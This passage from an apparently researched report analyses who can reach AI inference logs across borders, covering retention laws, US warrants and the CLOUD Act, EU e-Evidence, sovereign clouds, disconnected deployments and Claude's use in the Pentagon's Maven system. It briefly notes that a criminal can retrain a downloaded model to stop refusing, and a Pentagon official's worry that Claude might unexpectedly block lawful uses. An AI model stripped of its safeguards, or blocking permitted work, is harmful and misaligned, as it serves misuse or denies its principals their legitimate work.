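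An EU country that imposed an Indian-style duty to keep everyone's AI logs would probably have to defend it in court. Opponents challenged a 2022 Belgian law that makes telecoms companies keep certain data about communications and users' locations. On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice but doesn't bind it, concluded that several of the law's rules conflict with EU law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). He would allow countries to require blanket retention only if companies kept the categories of data strictly apart, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's private life. The case isn't about AI, but a typical inference log puts the account, the time and the question in a single record, and the question alone can reveal more about a person than a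 month of their phone locations.

### Delete, keep and do not export

Suppose that in 2028 the bank pays a contractor in Bengaluru to run its hiring tool, and the contractor's logs include applicants' names and extracts from their CVs. The bank rejects an applicant in Frankfurt, who asks it to erase her data. The GDPR may require the bank to delete her log entry, but CERT-In requires the contractor to keep it in India for 180 days. The GDPR's transfer rules also restrict sending the entry to India.

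The bank's own copy in Frankfurt is the easier problem, though it isn't clear which of two European laws takes precedence. The GDPR doesn't require a company to erase data that EU law obliges it to keep, while the AI Act's six-month retention duty applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. It is probably sensible for the bank to keep a bare record of the event for six months and remove the CV, which Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require. The bank may also keep what it needs to defend a legal claim, and the applicant might want it to if she suspects the tool of discrimination.

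The copy in Bengaluru is harder to deal with because the GDPR's exception covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so CERT-In's direction doesn't excuse the bank from erasing anything. The contractor could send its logs to Frankfurt and delete the originals, but CERT-In might not accept that, depending on which of its two answers it follows. The transfer to India was a problem even before the applicant complained. India has no adequacy decision, so the bank would normally have used standard clauses, in which both sides confirm that they know of no local law that would stop the contractor from keeping its promises. A contractor that has to retain what the bank tells it to delete would struggle to confirm that honestly.

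The bank can avoid most of this by keeping names and CVs out of the Indian log. The contractor would record a random number for each applicant, along with times and errors, and the bank would keep the list matching numbers to names in Frankfurt. When the applicant asks for erasure, the bank deletes her line from the list, and the contractor keeps an entry that should no longer identify her. CERT-In hasn't specified which logs it wants, so a log like this may well satisfy it. But if someone tampers with the tool, the Indian log will show when it ran but not what anyone asked it to do.

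## Court orders and warrants that cross borders

Storage laws determine where the bank keeps its logs and when it deletes them, but not which countries' police can get them in the meantime. A court enforces its orders against people and companies rather than servers, by imposing fines, seizing property or jailing people. A judge in New York who wants a file from a server in Frankfurt therefore orders a company within her jurisdiction to retrieve it.

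Courts were ordering companies to hand over records held abroad long before cloud computing. In the 1980s, a Florida grand jury wanted records that the Bank of Nova Scotia held at its Caribbean branches, where secrecy laws restricted disclosure. Prosecutors served the subpoena on the bank's Miami office, and a federal court fined the bank $25,000 a day for its delay, for a total of $1.825 million.

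### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant in a drugs investigation for the contents of an email account. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin. It handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails, arguing that American warrants have no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from America, so nobody needed to search anything in Ireland.

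The dispute was about whether the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on access to data held by communications and computing companies, applied to data stored abroad. Congress hadn't specified. The district court sided with the government in 2014, but the appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, reasoning that the law's main purpose was to protect privacy and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin. Under that reasoning, a company could put evidence beyond a warrant's reach by moving files abroad.

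The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. On 23 March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether or not it is in the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Court dismissed the case as moot without ruling on the dispute.

The Act covers companies that carry electronic communications or offer computer storage or processing to the public. AWS clearly qualifies, and AI developers probably do too. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* cites the Stored Communications Act when it explains how police can ask the company to preserve data.

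### Possession, custody or control

A company has possession or custody of a log if the file is on its machines. It has control if it can get the file from whoever holds it. Some American courts require a legal right to obtain the file, while others accept the practical ability to do so.

*Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (2025), by the Canadian law firm Osler, explains that American police can serve an order on a company's US entity even when a foreign parent or affiliate holds the data. The court then has to decide, as a question of fact, whether the US entity controls the data. An American parent can usually tell its German subsidiary to hand over a file, but a three-person sales office in Boston usually can't tell its headquarters in Munich to do the same.

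That may not protect the company in Munich, because an American court may have jurisdiction over it directly. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a white paper from the law firm CMS, warns that the Act can reach a European company that sells to American customers. It also cites a paper from the Dutch cybersecurity agency suggesting that the Act might reach a company that employs Americans with access to the data.

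The requirement of control can also mean that a developer has nothing to hand over. If prosecutors served Anthropic with a warrant for the Frankfurt bank's Bedrock prompts, Anthropic could truthfully answer that AWS has the prompts and Anthropic can't get them. The prosecutors would then go to AWS.

### What each order reaches

American investigators need stronger grounds to read a prompt than to learn who sent it.

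| Order | What investigators must show | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to the investigation | Name, address, payment details, session times |
| Court order | Specific facts showing the records are relevant and material | Other records about the account's use |
| Search warrant | Probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime | Prompts and answers |

The last row simplifies a disagreement. Osler says that content requires a warrant. CMS, describing the text of the 1986 Act, says that a subpoena or court order can be used to obtain messages more than 180 days old, or data held by a remote computing company. In 2010, however, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the US Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and large providers have insisted on warrants since. Anthropic gives a search warrant as its example of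 a demand for prompts.

Misuse flags are hard to place in the table. Federal law defines a communication's contents as any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". Under that definition, a record that an account sent 200 requests on Tuesday is metadata, but a classifier's rating of one request as "biological weapons, severe" describes what the user asked about. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that police need a warrant for the rating. No court seems to have ruled on this.

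### Challenging an order

A provider can object that a demand is too broad or legally defective, as it could with a domestic one. The CLOUD Act adds a procedure for cases where obeying would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. To use it, the provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the foreign law. The court then weighs both governments' interests, the penalties the provider might face, and other factors.

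The UK and Australia have such agreements. The EU had none when CMS wrote in early 2026, so AWS would have to rely on comity for the Frankfurt bank's data. Comity is an older doctrine under which courts try to avoid forcing people to break foreign law. According to CMS, it helps a company that has acted in good faith and would probably face severe sanctions abroad. CMS knew of no cloud provider that had needed to test this in court. One reason may be that American prosecutors need approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs before they seek data held abroad.

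The bank may not get to object, because a court can forbid the provider from telling its customer about a demand. In that case, only the provider knows there is a demand to challenge.

### Intelligence demands

The CLOUD Act created no surveillance powers and doesn't permit bulk collection, as Osler emphasises. But American intelligence agencies have used a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), to target foreigners outside the United States and collect foreign intelligence. They don't need to suspect anyone of a crime. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time. The government then directs companies to help it collect particular people's communications, without a separate court order for each person.

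Section 702 lets intelligence agencies target a foreigner abroad without convincing a judge that he in particular is a proper target. A trade-finance manager in Frankfurt who asks a model about payments to an Iranian shipping company could interest an agency even if he has done nothing illegal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that agencies use this power on hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year.

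Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire. The special court reportedly approved the latest set in March 2026 for one year, so they could last until March 2027. Companies can challenge a directive before the court, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey. Once the directives expire, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It probably could not show this for the manager in Frankfurt.

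The lapse may not last. On 18 November, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to revive the power through the annual defence bill. On 20 November, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named two senior Democrats who were pushing for renewal before the new Congress sits.

### Civil discovery

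In a civil case, the parties can demand evidence from each other. American court rules cover evidence in a party's "possession, custody, or control", so a company sued in New York may have to produce its own logs from anywhere in the world. The news organisations suing OpenAI obtained ChatGPT conversations through such demands.

Litigants have a harder time getting someone else's prompts from a provider that isn't a party to the case. The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving content to a private litigant who has only a subpoena, so the litigant has to ask the user for it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate procedure for civil requests in April and promises to notify users, where the law allows, before it discloses anything.

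Courts outside the United States also claim jurisdiction over foreign AI companies. In a copyright case against OpenAI, an Ontario court found a "real and substantial connection" to the province partly because people there could use OpenAI's services, according to JD Supra's *No Office, No Problem*. The ruling was about whether OpenAI had to face the case in Ontario, but a company that has to defend a case usually has to disclose evidence too.

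### Treaties and direct orders

The traditional way to get evidence from another country is through a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT). If police in Ottawa want a log from France, the Canadian government sends a request to the French government, which checks it and has a French authority order the company to hand over the log. The log then goes back through both governments. The company has to obey only its own country's law, but Osler notes that the process can take months or years.

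CLOUD Act agreements remove the provider's government from most of the process of getting data from abroad. Under the agreement between the UK and the United States, in force since 3 October 2022, British investigators can send an order directly to an American provider. The order must target specific people or accounts, and it can't target Americans or people in the United States.

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce or preserve data, wherever the data is. Denmark doesn't take part. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Prosecutors can order subscriber details for any crime. A demand for content needs approval from a judge or court, and the crime must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Providers from outside the EU that offer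 services there must name an establishment or representative to receive these orders. A prosecutor in Lyon could therefore send an order to an American company's office in Dublin without asking the Irish or American government for help.

The regulation may not cover every AI service. It covers services that let users communicate with each other, a few technical ones such as domain registries, and services that process data for users, but these last only if storage is "a defining component". ChatGPT probably qualifies because it keeps a history that people return to, but a model that answers through an API and keeps nothing may not.

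### Laws that forbid disclosure

Some laws restrict companies from obeying foreign orders. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as an MLAT. But the article preserves the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data, so a company may still be able to comply if it has a legal basis and one of those grounds applies.

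Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. Without an international agreement, a company may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, including that the order is specific and that a court can review the company's objections. In the log of the Frankfurt bank's coding agent, the GDPR could cover a depositor's name and the Data Act could cover the source code around it.

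China's rules are stricter. Its Data Security Law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval, and its Personal Information Protection Law has a similar ban for personal information. If the bank's Shanghai branch kept its logs in China, it would need that approval before sending them to a prosecutor in Frankfurt, even though the prosecutor and the bank are both German.

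Keeping a log in Shanghai or Frankfurt can give the company a legal duty to refuse a foreign order. But it doesn't remove the company from the foreign court's jurisdiction, so the court can still punish it for refusing.

In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* that a French law against supplying evidence for foreign proceedings didn't stop American judges from ordering French companies to produce it. Judges also consider how likely the foreign penalty is. France had convicted almost nobody under that law, which made it a weak excuse for withholding evidence. A provider would have a stronger excuse if it faced a Chinese regulator with a record of punishing disclosure.

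### Canada's order to OVHcloud

European providers can still face foreign orders for data. Canada is prosecuting the French cloud company OVHcloud for refusing to hand over data. OVHcloud advertises itself partly on the common claim that European companies can avoid such orders by choosing a European provider.

On 19 April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained an order for subscriber and account data linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, the UK and Australia. The police served OVH's Canadian subsidiary instead of using the treaty with France, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*.

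OVH's subsidiary had no technical access to the data, so OVH might have won an argument about what the subsidiary controlled. On 25 September 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice relied instead on the French parent company's "virtual presence" in Canada, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. She reasoned that because the parent offered services there, it had to obey a Canadian order wherever its servers were. OVH applied for judicial review. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, points out that the judge was ordering a French company to break a French law meant to protect French sovereignty.

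Canada then charged the parent and the subsidiary with disobeying the order and obstructing justice. OVHcloud (2026) announced on 31 July that it would fight the charges. Boero (2026), in *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud*, reported that the company was relying on the legal independence of its subsidiaries. OVHcloud also says French authorities have offered to process a treaty request within weeks. If so, Canada could have had the data long ago, since it brought the charges more than two years after the order.

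The case shows that firms outside the US are exposed too, although the charges are unresolved and the police wanted account data, not content. Osler cites two earlier Canadian cases in which courts made foreign companies with a virtual presence produce data stored abroad. OVHcloud was exposed because it does business in Canada, where it has two data centres that a court could presumably seize. A host that operated only in France and sold only to French customers would be much less exposed to an Ontario court order.

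American orders matter more to Europeans in practice because American companies hold so much of their data. Philippe Latombe, the French politician who challenged the EU-US data framework, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the European cloud market.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

Critics of American clouds often quote an answer that Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, gave under oath to a French Senate committee on public procurement on 10 June 2025. Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) confirms the date, which some press reports got wrong. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he was asked about data that French public bodies entrust to Microsoft through UGAP, the state's central purchasing body.

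The committee asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass this data to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. He replied, in PPC Land's translation, "No, I cannot guarantee it." In the Senate's report, as quoted by Brussels Signal, the question is about foreign authorities in general. Carniaux also testified that Microsoft resists unfounded requests but, ActuIA reported, added, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

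Carniaux told the senators that, according to Microsoft's transparency reports, no European company had been affected by such an order in recent years. His colleague Pierre Lagarde testified that since January 2025 European customers' data had stayed in the EU while being stored, moved or processed. Their testimony was consistent, because Lagarde was describing Microsoft's normal operations and Carniaux was describing what would happen if a valid American order required an exception.

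Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified under oath on 13 May 2026 that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities, according to the transcript in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Her statement covers only past disclosures and public-sector customers, so it gives a private bank little assurance. CMS cites Microsoft figures showing that in the second half of 2024 the company gave American police content from five non-American business customers who stored it outside the United States, none of them in the EU or its neighbouring free-trade countries. Amazon reports no such disclosures of AWS business or government customers' content to the US government since it began counting in 2020.

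### How often governments ask AI companies

OpenAI receives far more requests for user data than Anthropic does, and the number it receives is rising quickly. Both companies count requests for content separately from requests for metadata, which they call "non-content". In an emergency request, police ask for data without a court order because someone's life or safety is at risk.

| Company | Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
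|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic had published no later request figures when it updated its *Transparency Hub* in July 2026.

Companies don't comply with every request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, 146 of 224 non-content requests and one of ten emergency requests, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, but for only seven of 20 non-content requests.

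These numbers are small for services with so many users. The 62 content disclosures involved 84 accounts, whereas one civil order in the New York Times case covered 20 million conversations. Police also learn much more from companies' own reports. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026.

The counts leave out some of the demands that worry Europeans most. Anthropic reports national security demands separately, after a year's delay and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024. Police demands to AWS or Microsoft about AI models on their clouds would appear in those companies' reports, mixed with requests for email and other data.

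### A warrant for the Frankfurt bank's logs

Suppose American prosecutors suspect a manager at the Frankfurt bank of disguising payments for a sanctioned client. They want to read what he asked the bank's internal assistant, which runs on Fable through Bedrock in a European region.

If AWS holds the prompts for its 30-day misuse review, the prosecutors' job is fairly easy. They can send AWS a preservation request, which needs no judge and obliges it to keep a copy of what it has for 90 days, renewable once. That gives them time to get a warrant. Because AWS is an American company and has the prompts in its possession, storing them in Europe is no defence by itself. AWS could object that disclosure would break the GDPR, but it couldn't use the CLOUD Act's special procedure for such objections because Germany has no agreement under the Act. The manager's employer might not hear about this until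 later.

Customer-held logs make the prosecutors' job harder, but how much harder depends on who controls the encryption keys. If the bank keeps the log in its AWS account, AWS still has the encrypted file on its disks. CMS and Osler agree that the CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data, and Osler describes customer-controlled encryption as a way to remove data from the provider's control. Osler's description is convincing if the bank keeps the keys on its own machines and AWS can never use them.

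This argument is less convincing under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where AWS's software regularly decrypts the log to look for misuse. A prosecutor could argue that a company that can read a file every day has control of it. AWS could answer that only its software has access, for one agreed purpose, and that the bank can withdraw the keys at any time. A bank that adopts the scheme to keep its prompts away from American courts should get legal advice, because its designers were solving a different problem.

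If the log is on the bank's own servers, prosecutors have to get it from the bank. They can ask Germany for help under a treaty or, if the bank has a New York branch, serve a subpoena there, as earlier prosecutors did in Miami. Either way, the bank can hire lawyers to contest the demand, but a dishonest manager might also learn of it and start deleting records.

When nobody keeps the prompts, a warrant can't recover them. AWS would still have the metadata, which might show that the manager used the assistant an hour before each suspicious payment, but not what he asked it. The prosecutors would also look for copies elsewhere, such as a transcript on his laptop.

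### Orders to start logging

An ordinary warrant reaches only existing records, so it doesn't require a provider to start keeping prompts for a customer with zero retention, such as a bank. A preservation request doesn't require this either. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation covers only data the provider has stored when it receives the order.

Other kinds of order do cover future communications. The US Wiretap Act lets a judge authorise the interception of electronic communications as they happen, for up to 30 days at a time, if ordinary methods have failed or seem unlikely to succeed. The judge can also order the provider to help. A prompt on its way to a model probably counts as such a communication, though no published decision seems to have tested this. Section 702 directives are also designed to cover future communications.

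In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a site that helped people find pirated films, to start logging its visitors' internet addresses. Film studios were suing the site, which ran its servers in the Netherlands and had deliberately kept no record of its visitors. The judge reasoned that the addresses passed through the server's memory and were therefore stored information that the site controlled. She rejected the argument that Dutch privacy law stood in the way. TorrentSpy then blocked American users. The judge stressed that she wasn't requiring every litigant to save whatever passes through memory, but the same reasoning could apply to a prompt held in a GPU's memory for a few seconds.

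Proton, a Swiss email company, had a similar experience without any American involvement. It had advertised that by default it didn't log users' internet addresses. In 2021 French police investigating climate activists asked Switzerland for help, and the Swiss authorities ordered Proton to start recording one user's address. Proton complied, but it couldn't hand over the contents of the user's emails because they were encrypted with keys it didn't have.

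An AI provider usually can't claim that it is unable to read a prompt, because its machines hold the prompt in readable form while the model processes it. OpenAI, for example, could comply with a court order to record one account's future prompts. If a bank runs an open model on its own machines, no provider is involved, so the court would have to address its order to the bank.

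## Sovereign clouds, disconnected systems and classified networks

A bank that runs an open model on its own machines has no AI provider that a foreign court could give orders to or that could switch the model off. Many European governments and companies want some of that independence without building their own data centres. Cloud companies sell them sovereign clouds, which are services designed to limit foreign control over data, staff or operations.

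### Foreign access and being cut off

People who want sovereign clouds worry that a foreign government will read their data, which Microsoft's Anton Carniaux told the French Senate he couldn't rule out. They also worry that a foreign government, or a supplier obeying it, will cut them off.

In the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law, the European Commission warns that foreign laws can force cloud companies to hand over data and that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could interrupt services. European companies' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and hasn't recovered, so a ministry that lost its American provider might struggle to find a European one with enough capacity.

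Fable 5's first customers lost access to the model in June 2026, when the US export directive took it off the market until 1 July. A hospital in Lyon that had started to rely on Fable would have lost it for nearly three weeks, whichever region it had chosen.

Europeans also cite an older case. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court. The denial didn't reassure everyone, because sanctions law might one day require an American company to suspend such services.

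Supporters of sovereignty may still want to use foreign technology. The Commission's research centre defines EU digital sovereignty as "strategic independence in the digital domain while remaining open", according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for its members.

A safeguard against one of these dangers may not protect against the other. If a hospital encrypts its stored prompts with its own keys, they will be harder for a foreign prosecutor to read, but the supplier can still withdraw the model.

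### A European region of an American cloud

An ordinary European region gives the customer the least independence, because an American company still runs it. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Amit Eyal Govrin, an analyst at theCUBE Research, as saying that when AWS's Frankfurt region breaks down, the alert might go to an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad, who would then need access to the system.

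Microsoft tries to limit this with its Sovereign Public Cloud. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, its Data Guardian feature allows remote access only by Microsoft staff who live in Europe, and customers can keep their encryption keys on their own hardware. The firm warns that some critics call such offers "sovereignty-washing", and that a promise the provider can change on its own is worth less than a control an auditor can check.

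The provider still looks for misuse, keeps whatever log the model's terms require, installs updates, and can withdraw the model. In return, the customer gets the widest choice of frontier models, including Fable through Bedrock.

### A separate European subsidiary

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. German subsidiaries of Amazon run it with staff in the EU, separately from AWS's other regions. In Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a presentation sponsored by AWS, the company's Mustafa Isik distinguishes data sovereignty from operational sovereignty. Data sovereignty covers where the data is and which operators can reach it. Operational sovereignty includes whether the cloud can keep working through a disruption. AWS designed this cloud to keep running if disconnected from the rest of the company, and promised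 to give authorised European staff a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it.

A copy of AWS's code wouldn't give those employees any right to use Claude, which belongs to Anthropic. AWS revoked access to Fable in June when Anthropic asked it to. A European subsidiary's contract would presumably require it to comply with the same request, even if every server in Brandenburg was working.

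The sovereign cloud's documentation site has the same misuse rules as Bedrock elsewhere, so AWS would hold and review Fable traffic there too. AWS may report apparent child abuse images to the American clearing house or "a relevant authority", so a report about a customer in Munich could go to the United States. AWS warns on the same page that services vary by region, so Fable may not be available in Brandenburg even though the rules cover it. A customer would need to check that cloud's own list of models.

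Amazon still owns the subsidiary, so it remains disputed whether an American court could obtain the subsidiary's data. Govrin's team graded 40 offerings from seven large cloud companies, and Anthony reports that none of the seven had solved the problem the CLOUD Act poses.

### A local operator with American software

Some European companies run American cloud software themselves. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud and office software in France. Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology there. In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos offers Microsoft's cloud to public bodies.

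The local company employs the operators and holds the provider's logs, so it would normally look for misuse. Microsoft or Google writes the software, and the local company checks and installs each update. If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop supplying Bleu, Bleu's servers would keep running at first, but they would stop receiving security fixes. After a year without fixes, they would be easy for hackers to attack.

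The choice of models is likely to be narrower, since the developer has to let another company run its model and the operator has to install it. SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 that Delos would offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector, with a launch planned for 2026. A tax office in Hamburg using such a service would depend on a German operator, American cloud software and an American model. OpenAI would see the tax office's prompts only if the contract and the system allowed it. The German operator would have to detect misuse, such as an official using the model to look up his ex-wife.

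### Disconnected installations

A disconnected, or air-gapped, system has no link to the internet or to its supplier. The customer or a contractor keeps the machines in its own building and brings in updates by hand after checking them. Google has offered its Gemini models on such systems since August 2025. Microsoft said in February 2026 that customers could run large AI models on disconnected hardware. Its Microsoft 365 Local lets customers run office software in a similar way.

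A developer can supply a misuse classifier with a model that runs on a disconnected system, but an alert can't reach the developer unless somebody physically carries it out. If the customer's security team ignores an alert, nobody else knows there was one. The customer-held logs that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to businesses are a less strict arrangement, because the developer's or the cloud company's software still reads the text and can send a warning.

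The developer still has some influence after delivery. Its training shapes what the model refuses to do, and the model will tend to refuse the same requests after delivery as before. The developer also decides whether to supply the next version. It can use confidential computing to let the customer run the model without being able to copy the weights, which is the reverse of WhatsApp's use of the technology because the secrets are kept from the owner of the building. A developer could even release the decryption key for a limited time, which would let it eventually shut the model off. A customer worried about being cut off therefore needs to know what happens when the licence expires, even if the system is disconnected from the network.

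### Downloaded models

A customer can run an open-weight model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron or OpenAI's gpt-oss, on any hardware it chooses. The developer has no log and runs no checks, and it can't update or withdraw a copy somebody has already saved. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can sue only over violations it hears about.

AWS seems to accept that centrally logging the use of open-weight models achieves little. On Bedrock, it keeps flagged traffic for OpenAI's other models but not for gpt-oss, presumably because a criminal could avoid logging by running gpt-oss on their own hardware.

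The customer can do its own monitoring. OpenAI also publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies text under a policy the user writes. The Frankfurt bank could run it beside a downloaded coding model, keep every prompt, and catch an employee who asked for help stealing from a depositor. But the bank could not learn whether the same method had worked at other banks the week before. A criminal who downloads the coding model will not install the classifier, and can train his copy to stop refusing.

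This arrangement gives the customer the most independence, but one drawback is reduced capability. Claude and Gemini cannot be downloaded, so a public body that insists on full control cannot use them.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the log | Who looks for misuse | Who can update or withdraw the model | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European region of a US cloud | Provider, if the model's terms require it, and customer | Provider | Provider, or developer through its contract | Widest choice, including Fable |
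| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's European operation and customer | AWS | AWS, or developer through its contract | Those on that cloud's own list |
| Bleu, S3NS, Delos | Local operator and customer | Probably the local operator | Operator installs updates, supplier can stop sending them | Varies, with OpenAI models planned for Delos |
| Disconnected installation | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor | Customer installs updates, supplier may control the licence | Gemini from Google |
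| Downloaded model | Customer, if it wants one | Customer | Customer alone | Open-weight models only |

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. Its sovereignty rules would sort cloud services sold to public bodies into four "Union assurance levels". The requirements in the table come from Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. The last column is an estimate because no authority has assessed any service yet.

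| Level | Main requirements | Who checks | What might qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | The provider itself | A European region of a US cloud |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU, a cybersecurity certificate, and measures against foreign access and sanctions | Independent auditor | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
| 3 | European ownership and control, or an approved foreign country | Independent auditor | Bleu, S3NS or Delos |
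| 4 | No foreign control over the provider or over how its software develops | Independent auditor | A European provider that controls its own software |

Level 4 would probably rule out Bleu, because Microsoft controls the development of the software Bleu runs. It might also rule out Claude on an entirely European cloud, if the auditors counted a model as one of the service's software components.

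Every public body would need at least level 1. Within a year of the Act taking effect, and every two years afterwards, each member state would decide which public activities need a higher level. It would consider how sensitive the data is, what harm unlawful foreign access could do, and what would happen if the service stopped. Only activities that help preserve "public order" would qualify, in areas such as defence, policing, health and energy. A public body that had to change provider would have up to 12 months to do so.

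Under one of the Act's exceptions, an authority could buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one offered a reasonable alternative, provided it hadn't written the tender so narrowly that recognised services were excluded. Suppose a health ministry wants a model to read scans, and the best one is available only through an unrecognised American cloud. The ministry could argue that using the second-best model would lead to more deaths. A rival offering an open model on French servers would reply that the ministry had set its accuracy requirement so that only one product could meet it.

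Level 3 makes an exception for "associated third countries", which the Commission could approve if they meet six conditions. The conditions include having a GDPR adequacy decision and having no measures that compel providers to disrupt service or that block the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States would have trouble meeting them after the June directive. But *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, warns that the Commission could decide on a country's approval after the Act has passed, and recommends a public consultation first.

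Irion and Warso think the Act would mostly preserve the status quo. They estimate that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1 without anyone assessing its risks, and they point out that level 2 leaves room for American companies' sovereign clouds. They also found a gap that affects inference logs. The Act would restrict foreign companies from training AI on data that the service generates, but doesn't explicitly extend this restriction to all customer data. So it might protect a count of a ministry's requests, which the service generates, better than the text of those requests, which is customer data.

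The Frankfurt bank wouldn't have to follow the procurement rules, which cover public bodies. Banks are among the private companies that could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory for critical sectors. The levels presumably wouldn't apply to a city council that ran a downloaded model on its own servers, because it wouldn't be buying a cloud service.

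On 18 November 2026 the Act was still a proposal that the Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree on. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament wanted the Act to give Europe greater control over essential technologies. According to the Parliament's briefing, several European groups support the Act, while other groups, mostly non-European, call it discriminatory. In *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had doubts about the evidence and gave the impact assessment a negative second opinion, but it let the department in charge proceed.

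### Claude in the Maven system

The US military wants to be independent of its AI suppliers, much as Europeans want to be independent of American ones. On a classified network, the military decides who may enter the building, who may read the logs, and whether anyone outside learns what the logs contain.

Claude reached the Pentagon partly through Palantir, an American software company whose Maven Smart System helps the military plan strikes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using a platform that ran Claude.

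Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the school strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use didn't violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. He could judge the kind of use Anthropic had agreed to, but without knowing what Claude did, he couldn't say whether the person who approved this strike had really checked the target.

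No public record establishes whether Claude was involved. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Iran doesn't have the logs, but it has accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude in its military operations, as International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reported on 25 November.

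### Who could control the deployed model

Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing about control before the war. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official told Axios that those categories had a lot of grey area (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The official said the department couldn't work if it had to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or if Claude unexpectedly blocked some of them.

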